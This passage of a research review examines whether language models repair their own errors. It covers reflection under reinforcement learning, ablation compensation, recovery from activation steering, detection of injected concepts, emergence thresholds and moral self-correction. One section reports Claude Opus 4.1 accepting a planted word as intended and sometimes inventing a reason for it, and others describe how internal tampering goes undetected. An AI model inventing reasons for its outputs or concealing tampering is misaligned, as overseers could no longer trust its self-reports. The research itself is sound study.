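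Tang and colleagues also tested whether training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They drew 1,024 solutions to each problem and recorded how often at least one was right. This rate rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. They conclude that the model first discovers new ways to reason and then learns to use them more reliably.

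The early rise doesn't require a new ability, though. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. If training makes a success ten times as likely, that chance rises to 64%. An existing behavior that became more common would therefore look like a discovery. Tang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can't go beyond what the model learned in pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with the word "discovery".

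Reasoning traces could make up much of the difference between the two sizes. The smaller base model scored 86.2% on AIME 2024 after training on solutions from a model that had already been through zero-RL, compared with about 71% after zero-RL alone. This suggests that a model can learn from examples what it is slow to find by trial and error, though the scores measure accuracy rather than self-repair.

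The traces don't need to be long to be useful. Before using the solutions for training, Tang and colleagues chose the shortest correct one for each problem and had the model cut steps it judged redundant, including repeated checks. They had found that zero-RL kept lengthening answers even to easy questions the model already got right. In tests on the smaller model, doubling the length limit nearly doubled the average answer length but barely increased the reward, so much of what looks like careful deliberation in these models may add little.

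### Whether reflection repairs anything

The most direct way to study this is to look for places where a model changes its approach mid-solution. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for these changes in more than a million solutions. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, and also trained one of the models on cryptic crosswords and a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o labelled the changes of approach, and its labels on mathematics agreed well with human ones. The table gives the results for MATH-500.

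| Model | Solutions with a change of approach | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |

Changes of approach were rare, and solutions that contained one were much less likely to be right. The paper's most prominent comparison, 2.57% accuracy with a change and 16.44% without, is less informative because it combines all three tasks for the smallest Qwen model, and about 83% of the changes came from the sliding-block puzzle, which the model almost never solved. On crosswords, solutions with a change were right more often than those without (20.1% versus 9.6%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant once the researchers compared answers to the same clue.

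They also report results for DeepSeek-R1, but these are hard to trust. R1 changes its approach in 5% of solutions according to one set of figures and in at most 0.25% according to another. Its reported accuracy when it doesn't change its approach is 54%, far below the 89.5% that Kou and colleagues measured on the same benchmark for a much smaller model trained on R1's traces.

We would expect low accuracy after a change of approach even if reflection worked, so it doesn't by itself show that insight is an illusion, as the title calls it, or that changes of approach are symptoms of unstable reasoning, as the abstract describes them. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem and goes wrong in 10. It notices 5 of the errors and repairs 2. Its accuracy is 40% when it changes approach and about 95% when it doesn't, but reflection has raised the number of right answers from 90 to 92. Comparing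 attempts at the same problem, as the researchers did in some analyses, doesn't remove this difficulty, because a model is more likely to change approach in the attempts that have gone wrong.

They also looked for "aha moments" under a stricter definition, which had three conditions:

- The model had failed on the problem at every earlier checkpoint.
- It had rarely changed its approach to that problem before.
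- At the current checkpoint, solutions with a change were more accurate than the average solution.

Such moments were very rare. But a model that inherited a useful habit of reflection from its base model could never meet the second condition, even if it repaired many errors. The definition is therefore a poor test of whether reflection helps, though it fairly tests DeepSeek's claim that something new appears in training.

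The training was also light, raising Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%. Changes of approach didn't become more common or more useful, but this is weak evidence about a model like R1-Zero, which training changed far more.

Forcing the model to reconsider avoids the problem of comparing good attempts with bad ones. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked Qwen2.5-1.5B each question a second time, with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers right and 23,500 right answers wrong. On crosswords the corresponding numbers were 5,380 and 5,004, a net gain of only 376.

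By these counts, the second pass corrected about 23% of the wrong mathematics answers and made about 23% of the right ones wrong. The model gained only because it had twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At these rates, reconsidering would lower the accuracy of a model that started above about 51%. The gain is still larger than a fresh attempt would bring on average. The sentence may have helped the model find errors, made it reason for longer, or led it to put its answer where the scoring program could read it.

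The gain was larger for answers on which the model had been most uncertain, measured by how evenly it spread probability across possible next tokens. The model's unprompted changes of approach didn't become reliably helpful on those answers. This suggests that the model was missing opportunities to reconsider and might do better if it reflected at different times.

Other studies of finished reasoning models give mixed evidence on whether written reflection matters. According to Kou and colleagues, *First Try Matters* (2025) by Kang and co-authors found that models that keep reflecting after reaching an answer mostly confirm it. Another study found that preventing models from writing words like "wait" did little harm to their performance. However, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that changes of direction tend to occur where probes of the model's internal activity detect a change in the answer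 it favours, so at least some of these passages accompany a real change and aren't just a style of writing.

The technical reports on zero-RL also contain evidence that reflective behaviour grows during training. SimpleRL-Zoo, which applied zero-RL to a range of open models, tracked reflection using both keywords and a language model's judgements. Kou and colleagues found almost no use of "wait" in the SimpleRL-Zoo models they tested. The models may have learned to express their checking with different words, which a language-model judge could detect but a search for "wait" would miss. But such judges can be badly wrong, as one was about the trend in OLMo-3.

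A reasoning model that checks its work as it goes will have fixed some of its errors before its first answer. Kang's finding that most reflection after that answer is confirmation therefore doesn't show that reasoning models repair little. Tsui's results with planted errors show that training on traces can produce this kind of repair. Neither those results nor counts of the word "wait" show how often a model trained this way would make and repair such errors when no experimenter plants them.

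## Recovery when the network's internal state is disturbed

Experimenters can also disturb a model's internal computation instead of its text and check whether the output recovers. Sometimes the rest of the network compensates and the text shows no sign of the disturbance. In other cases the model writes that something has gone wrong and starts again.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. It starts with a list of numbers for the token, and each layer adds its own numbers to those in the list. A typical layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) component, which works on each token separately. The numbers a component produces for a given text are its activations. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score for every possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability.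 Because the components' outputs are added together, each component contributes an identifiable amount to each score.

Ablation means switching off a component while the model runs. Experimenters replace the component's output with zeros, or with its output for an unrelated text, and leave the model's parameters unchanged.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues ablated each of the 32 layers in turn in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that stop just before a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the score of the intact model's most likely next word.

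"The Hydra Effect" reports that after an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked word, also lowered it less after the removal. The invented numbers below illustrate both responses.

| Contribution to the score of "baseball" | Intact network | Attention layer A removed |
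|---|---|---|
| Attention layer A | 3.0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer B | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Later MLP C | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Everything else | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 6.6 |

Layer A's direct effect is the 3.0 it adds to the score. The total effect of removing it is a drop of only 0.9, because B then adds 1.2 more and C subtracts 0.9 less. In the real model, the total effect was also smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also deprive later layers of information they need.

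Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was removed, restoring about 70% of the lost score. Their response was most predictable after the removal of attention layer 23, which accounted for 92% of the variation in how they changed. At that depth, however, nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs lowering the word's score less than before. The description of later layers replacing the lost contribution fits removals at earlier layers better.

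An earlier study had found similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small and suggested that dropout was the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the network learns not to depend on any one of them. But the developers of this Chinchilla model didn't use dropout, so it can't explain the effect there. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would also favour networks that can cope with the loss.

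### Where the compensation comes from

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and tested the models on general text rather than a list of facts. In models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-7B, they found that the rest of the network made up, on average, for part of the loss of many heads in the later layers.

Results varied widely around these averages. For some heads, the loss after removal had no clear relation to what the head had contributed. On some tokens, the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model predicted the next word better without the head.

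Part of the compensation comes from rescaling. Before the model computes the scores, it divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions count for more. If the divisor falls by 2%, a score of 10 rises to about 10.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect. In some models it happens even for heads in the last layer, where no later layer can compensate.

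Another part of the recovery comes from individual neurons in the MLPs that normally push a word's score down and do so less once the head is gone. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, but in more than 40% of the cases where one particular head mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of that head's contribution. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible differed from one text to another.

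Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that the models were built to compensate, but the division step made them more cautious. They speculate that the rest of the effect occurs because the running total serves as a draft prediction, and each layer reduces whatever error is left in it. If an early head fails to reduce an error, a later head can still do so. They found some support for this in heads that contribute less when their own output is already present in their input. However, some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have a backup, which is evidence against the explanation.

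There is no good evidence that compensation grows with model size. McGrath and colleagues tested a single model, so "emergent" in their subtitle can't mean what Wei and colleagues meant by it. Rushing and Nanda report compensation across model sizes and families, but they don't report that it increases with size. Compensation is already present in Pythia-160M, which has a fifth as many parameters as the smallest Qwen3.5 model that Chen and colleagues tested.

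Compensation resembles self-repair because it leaves a disturbed network close to where it would have been. But it doesn't require the network to detect anything, as the division step shows, and it doesn't correct answers. McGrath and colleagues tracked the word the model favoured, and the mechanism doesn't depend on that word being right, so it would also help to preserve a wrong answer.

### Restarting after a push off topic

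Recovery can also be visible in the text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic as the models answered questions. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. At every token of the answer, they boosted a feature unrelated to the question.

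The 38 questions were practical, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the strength of each push so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Claude 4.5 Haiku divided each answer into separate attempts wherever the text explicitly started over, and scored them.

In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the experimenters boosted a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second lost marks for an irrelevant law from optics, which the model presumably included because the feature was still boosted.

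| Model | Answers under steering | More than one attempt | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,512 | at most 1.2% | below 1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4,914 | at most 1.2% | below 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4,668 | at most 1.2% | below 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4,948 | 0.1% | at most 0.1% |

Without any push, none of the models restarted in 7,892 answers. This false-alarm rate is reassuring, but the answers averaged 91 out of 100, so there was little to correct. The 3.8% rate doesn't depend on using a sparse autoencoder. When McKenzie and colleagues instead pushed Llama-3.3-70B towards the subjects of random Wikipedia articles, it restarted and improved in 3.6% of 278 answers.

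Restarts were most common when the disturbance was slightly weaker than the usual setting. Stronger disturbances produced repetitive or garbled text, and weaker ones left little to recover from.

The difference between models is large, but it is poor evidence about the effect of size. Only the large Llama stands out, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that it differs from the others in more than its number of parameters. They also disturbed it earlier, 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48 to 62% in the other models. They chose that layer because it gave better results, and they suggest that an early disturbance leaves more layers in which to correct it. Some of the large model's advantage may therefore come from the choice of layer.

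The count also leaves out cases where a model returned to the topic without comment, so smaller models may recover more often than the table suggests. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second scoring method that included these cases, but it often gave credit for recovery where there was none. Answers that scored 8 or more out of 10 with this method averaged only 3.3 when a human reader rated them.

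### What triggers a restart

The model might restart because it detected the disturbance in its activations, or only because it read its own irrelevant text. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of off-topic answers into the start of Llama-3.3-70B's reply and let it continue without the disturbance. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. When the disturbance stayed on for the same questions, the model restarted in 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

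The text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and the disturbance hinders both detecting the mistake and repairing it. In this respect the experiment resembles the tests with planted errors, except that the mistake is glaring. A model that detects a digression about body positions in a lesson on probability may still miss a wrong sign in an equation. Even with such an obvious mistake, the undisturbed model continued without restarting in more than 86% of cases.

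Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain, since the push continues. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of text written under the push, scoring each for relevance:

- With no on-topic text to continue from, the model scored 8.7.
- After an on-topic passage as long as the model's own corrected text, it scored 30.4.
- The text that it wrote after its own restart scored 54.5.

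They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement and that something else explains the rest. Selection may account for part of that remainder. The 447 restarts in this comparison appear to be ones that had improved the answer, so their text was already filtered for quality, while the other continuations were not. A fairer comparison would include the restarts that failed.

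McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features inside the network that contribute to restarts. They compared activations when each question had its own answer with activations when the answers were shuffled among the questions, and found 26 features. Switching them all off reduced the share of answers with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%, a drop of 25%, and reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features that were about as active produced no drop.

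This is decent evidence that the features contribute to restarts, but three quarters of the repeated attempts remained with them switched off. About half of the features were more active when the answer was off topic, and the others were equally or less active. Switching off either group reduced restarts, which we wouldn't expect if the features simply detected off-topic answers. A check on 20 new questions gave similar results, but the fall in successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.8% was a difference of only three answers, from 12 to 9 out of roughly 240 per condition.

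Prompting and training both made models restart more often, but the restarts were about as likely to succeed as before. When Llama-3.3-70B was instructed to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself drifting, its rate of repeated attempts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, while the share of those attempts that improved the answer stayed about the same. The instruction had less effect on smaller models. McKenzie and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of going off topic and recovering, which made it restart more often but no more successfully.

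### Reporting an injected concept

A model could also detect a disturbance before it affects any text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. To find the activation pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations when he asked it to talk about dust and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, added this pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

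An answer counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect an injected concept, named the right one, wrote coherently and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, the model could infer the injection from its own output, as Llama probably did in the steering experiment.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. The released Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting a concept also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain its detections.

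At low injection strengths, the model usually failed to detect anything. After an injection of "ocean", it once denied having any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When "amphitheaters" was injected at a later layer, the model began to deny the injection, wrote the word mid-sentence, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. This counts as self-repair by the usual definition because a right answer replaced a wrong one, but the model's own text had revealed the disturbance.

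Detection also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey didn't mention the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the rate of positive answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had identified the concept.

### Differences between Claude models

Lindsey compared nine released models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. The two newest and most capable, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best at detection. Among the other seven, more capable models were not consistently better. Lindsey suggests that general improvements in models help with introspection, but the results of two closely related models are weak evidence for a trend. Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of these models, so the comparison can't show an effect of scale.

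Later training made a clear difference. Lindsey also tested unreleased versions built from the same base models as the released ones but trained differently afterwards to prevent refusals. Some older models did better in their unreleased versions, apparently because the released ones were reluctant to take part. Other unreleased versions often claimed to detect an injection when there was none. The base models he tested also made many false claims, and none identified injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms.

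Two models with the same pretraining can score very differently, and a refusal can be mistaken for an inability. Lindsey adds that he can't tell how much of the difference between released models comes from pretraining and how much from later training.

### What the reports track

Several groups have repeated the experiment on open-weight models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports signs that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and larger models detect injections, based on both the models' answers and the probabilities they assign to possible answers. A model may therefore contain some information about an injection even when it denies that one occurred.

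Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. The ranges show how much the results varied with the layer where they injected each concept.

| Model | Claimed a detection | Named the right concept | False claims without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

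These percentages exclude incoherent answers, so they aren't directly comparable with Claude's 20%. They do show that models from other developers also have the ability, and that models report a detection much more often than they name the right concept.

Qwen's wrong answers were "apple" 75% of the time, whichever concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is odd but not what it is. They attribute correct answers to the injection's ordinary effect of making the model more likely to mention the concept. In another experiment that supports this view, they made the model say the injected word earlier in the conversation. It then named the right concept much more often, but claimed a detection only somewhat more often.

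The table shows no false claims, but the controls are less reassuring. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It claimed to detect injections in itself more often than that, so some of the detection is probably real, but an unknown share of its positive answers reflects a tendency to say yes to strange questions.

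Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual in exactly those trials where the experimenter has altered its activations, so a model could get a perfect score by detecting only that its state is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any change to its activations by the experimenter. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt.

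Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect anomalies in general, and they see no good evidence of a separate ability to monitor their own states. A simple rule that flagged tampering whenever the activations grew too large would also pass the original test. Their conclusion seems right for the models they tested, though they couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey used. Lindsey acknowledges that he hasn't directly shown that the model represents its own states, and that the mechanism may be shallow.

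### Disturbances and ordinary errors

For self-repair, it hardly matters whether detection counts as introspection. A general anomaly detector would be useful if it also picked up a model's ordinary errors, but none of these experiments tests whether it would. In each experiment, the researchers created the disturbance, and it was usually unrelated to the topic. Ordinary errors often fit their context well, and there is no reason to expect a model's internal state to be unusual when it repeats a common misconception it has learned.

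Another of Lindsey's experiments gives a specific reason for doubt. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and put an unrelated word such as "bread" in its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, it was more likely to accept the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, didn't have this effect.

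Opus 4.1 therefore seems to distinguish its own words from planted ones partly by checking whether its earlier activations were leading up to them. This check could help it catch a planted error, but it would tend to miss the model's own mistakes, because these normally agree with the earlier activations, as "bread" did after the injection. Success with planted errors may thus overstate how well a model can catch its own, even when the errors are equally difficult.

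Detecting that something is odd is also not enough for self-repair, because the model would still have to locate the error. Tyen and colleagues found that PaLM 2 repaired far more wrong answers when it was given the location. The model would also need a low false-alarm rate on difficult but correct reasoning, which may look unusual too. The trials without an injection can't measure that rate, because they contain nothing unusual.

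A fairly simple experiment is missing. Researchers could take several sizes of one model family and measure how often each size detects injected concepts, how often it flags its own wrong answers, and how often it mistakenly flags its right ones. If models that were better at detecting injected concepts were no better at telling their wrong answers from their right ones, detecting disturbances would be a separate skill with little bearing on self-repair.

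## Why an ability can appear above a certain size, and why the threshold moves

Several of the studies discussed so far found a size below which some part of self-repair failed. Only the largest PaLM 2 model judged convincing wrong answers better than chance, and Qwen3.5 models stopped changing right answers to wrong ones somewhere between 2 and 4 billion parameters. Such a threshold can arise in several ways, some of which have little to do with what a smaller model can do.

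### Jumps in ability and jumps in the score

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which models scored close to chance until they reached a certain scale and then did much better. They stressed that nobody could have predicted these jumps by extrapolating from the smaller models. The table gives some of their examples.

| Ability | Models | Smallest size that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers with written working, after fine-tuning | LaMDA (Google) | 40 million parameters |
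| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Estimating whether a proposed answer is true | Anthropic models | 52 billion |
| Solving word problems better with step-by-step reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion |

The list doesn't include self-repair. The closest entry is the third row, where models proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. This gave better calibrated estimates than the usual method of comparing the probabilities of the answer options, but only at 52 billion parameters.

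The last row shows that failure may not be permanent. GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored at chance on that test even at their largest sizes, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was at fault. PaLM then succeeded without the major architectural change they had suggested.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous ones show smooth, predictable change. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* reproduces one of their examples, adding two four-digit numbers. The share of exactly right answers jumps, but the number of characters that separate a model's answer from the right one falls more gradually.

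A simple example is a task with ten steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success at each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |

The first 20-point improvement in per-step accuracy adds less than 3 points to the final score, and the second adds 32. On a test with 100 questions, the model in the first row has about a 9% chance of getting even one right. Its developers would probably see a score of zero, even after a real improvement to, say, 55% per step.

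Self-repair also takes several steps. The model has to notice the error, locate it, revise the answer and keep the revision. If each step succeeded 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, self-repair would succeed 6%, 24% or 66% of the time. This curve rises much more gradually than the one for ten steps, so the four steps alone wouldn't create a sharp threshold. But revising may itself take many steps, for example when an early error forces the model to redo everything after it.

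Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of their tasks, the models' loss improved with size even while scores stayed close to chance. But they thought the scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and so partial credit isn't an issue.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports them on this point. It tested partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test, with two continuous measures: the probability the model gave the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. On a question with four options, a model that gives each one 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, while a model that gives the right one 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.12. Both measures stayed flat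 until the models' pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then they improved.

A finer measure removes some jumps but not others. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists modular arithmetic and the transliteration of phonetic symbols among the tasks where jumps remain. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his colleagues accepted that some jumps could be genuine.

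A sudden improvement on a whole task can matter a great deal in practice, even when performance on each part improves smoothly. Someone who needs a working program gains little from one in which nine of ten functions are right. Windows on Theory compares this to an athlete in training, whose jump height increases steadily but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. The post adds that we may not know how to divide a real task into parts before a model has solved it, so we may be able to measure the smooth improvement only after the sudden one.

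That is a good reply to anyone who concludes that emergence is unimportant. But it doesn't show whether anything inside the model changed abruptly, and we need to know that to explain why small models fail at self-repair.

### What can produce a threshold

If a chain of steps causes the jump, each step should improve gradually when measured separately, and multiplying the steps' success rates should reproduce the jump. When the steps depend on one another, each rate has to be the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. If one step jumps by itself, the chain explains only part of the threshold.

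The net gain from unaided revision can also go from negative to positive as models grow, even if repairs and damage both change gradually. Suppose three models of increasing size each begin with 60% of their answers right. They repair 10%, 15% and 20% of their wrong answers and ruin 14%, 10% and 6% of their right ones. Revision changes their accuracy by −4.4, 0 and +4.4 points, so self-repair seems to appear just above the middle size. On a test where all three begin at 40% and the rates stay the same, the changes are +0.4, +5.0 and +9.6 points. The threshold is now below the smallest model, only because the starting accuracy is lower. Reporting repairs and damage separately would show when a threshold arises this way.

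A third possibility is that larger models retain patterns that are rare in the training data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out how this could happen in a simple network that learns many tasks at once. The network has room for a limited number of features, each of which helps with one task. In the long run it keeps the features with the highest utility:

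utility = frequency of the task × contribution of the feature to solving it

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the training data and a rare one 5%, and that the features of each task contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A feature's utility is its contribution multiplied by its task's share of the data. The common task's first five features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, while the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network with room for four features will use them all for the common task, however long it trains. It needs room for a fifth feature to learn anything lasting about the rare task. If the rare task made up 15% of the data, room for three would be enough.

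A small network learns from each rare example, but updates from the common tasks overwrite that learning before the next one arrives. To check this, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of rare examples the same but delivered them in bursts separated by gaps. Longer gaps hurt small networks much more than large ones.

They then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks. The tasks were comparing two tokens according to a hidden order and a form of modular addition. They varied how often the examples appeared, from about 1,000 in every batch of training text to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned rarer tasks, and they also succeeded on examples that weren't in the training data, so they hadn't just memorised the ones that were. Updates from ordinary text often interfered with the parameters that handled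 the comparison task in the 20-million-parameter model, but there was almost no such interference in the 1-billion-parameter model.

This account fits some of what we know about self-repair. Passages in which a writer corrects a mistake on the page are presumably rare in ordinary text, because most writers delete their mistakes. Small models might therefore fail to learn the pattern until developers add reasoning traces full of it. That would fit what happened to OLMo-3 during mid-training. Huang and colleagues also suggest that making a task more frequent in the training data may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger.

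But nobody has tested the account on self-repair. The invented tasks were only three tokens long, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues varied task complexity systematically only in the simple network, and they present their explanation as one of several that may all be partly right. A direct test would train several sizes of one model on different amounts of correction text. If rarity is the obstacle, more of this text should move the threshold to smaller models.

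Later models may also have had better data in general. On 14 tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while PaLM with only 62 billion did better than chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training data and some details of its architecture could explain this, but testing each difference separately would have cost too much. Separating the effect of data from that of size requires comparing two models of the same size trained on different data. Gandhi and colleagues came close to this comparison when they gave Llama-3.2-3B additional pretraining, which removed its disadvantage against Qwen without adding parameters.

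Sometimes a model has an ability that the prompt fails to bring out. A different prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning may then reveal it. But fine-tuning can also teach something new, so success afterwards doesn't prove that the ability was there before. The case for a hidden ability is stronger when the examples are few, come from other tasks, or contain wrong answers, since the model can't have learned the solutions from them.

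The test may be too hard or too easy to show a gain. If it is too hard, every model below some size scores zero, and if it is too easy, the larger models have almost nothing left to repair, as with GPT-4 on GSM8K. Repeating the experiment with easier and harder questions would show whether the threshold depends on the test's difficulty.

### Moral self-correction

The best-documented threshold that moved is for moral self-correction, the ability to avoid harmful output when instructed to. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) ran three experiments on Anthropic's models and found that the ability emerged at 22 billion parameters. Beyond that, it usually improved with model size and with more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. They suggested that models of this size can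 follow instructions and learn complex ideas about harm, such as stereotyping and discrimination.

Later studies reused their prompts on two tests, Winogender and BBQ. In Winogender, the model fills in a pronoun in a sentence about someone's occupation. BBQ includes questions about people from different social groups where the text doesn't contain the answer, and the right response to these is that nobody can tell. In the simplest version of the experiment, the model answers each question twice, once as written and once with an added request to avoid bias.

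This isn't self-repair in the usual sense, because the model doesn't need to look at its first answer. It may simply give a better answer because the prompt is better. The 2023 study of unaided revision raised the same objection to an earlier writing task. The skill that emerged at 22 billion parameters may therefore have been the ability to follow a particular kind of instruction.

In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested seven models: two versions of GPT-2 with 355 and 774 million parameters, OLMo with 1 billion, Microsoft's Phi-3 with 3.8 billion, and Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion. Phi-3 and all the larger models gave fairer answers when the prompt included the request. OLMo didn't improve and sometimes did worse, and the GPT-2 models couldn't produce answers in the required form.

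They conclude that the threshold is 3.8 billion parameters, but this is just the size of the smallest model that succeeded. They tested no model between 1 and 3.8 billion, so the threshold for this collection could be anywhere in that range. More seriously, Phi-3 was trained to follow instructions, while OLMo and the two GPT-2 models were not, so we can't tell whether OLMo failed because it was too small or because it lacked that training.

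Phi-3 also did better on BBQ than all three Llama 2 models, including the one with 18 times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues credit Phi-3's safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful responses. Safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model without it still improved on every test in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) chose that model partly because it had no safety training.

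Two other results from the study of smaller models suggest that following instructions mattered most, since neither requires a model to recognise a stereotype. When prompted to give biased answers, the Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters became more biased on every test. When prompted to use the pronoun "they", every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters got a perfect score on Winogender, because the scoring counts an answer as fair if it starts with "they", "their" or "them".

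The threshold also depended on the prompt. In another condition, the models first explained how to avoid bias and then answered. Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama did better on every test with this prompt than with the simple request. An experimenter who had used only this prompt might have reported that moral self-correction through reasoning emerges at 70 billion parameters.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, tested whether models that improve their answers can also tell which of their answers is better. The answers did improve. On BBQ questions about age, repeated requests to avoid bias raised Mistral's share of unbiased answers from 59% to 87%, and to 99% when it also reasoned first. In a second task, where the models continued pieces of text, feedback from a larger model reduced the average toxicity score of Mistral's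 continuations from 0.053 to 0.022.

The researchers then showed Mistral two of its own continuations from different rounds and had it choose the less toxic one. Its revisions had reduced toxicity more often than it chose correctly. On BBQ, they had it name the group that the text stereotyped, and it did worse after self-correction than without self-correction for four of six kinds of bias. They conclude that the models correct themselves without being sensitive to the moral difference between their answers.

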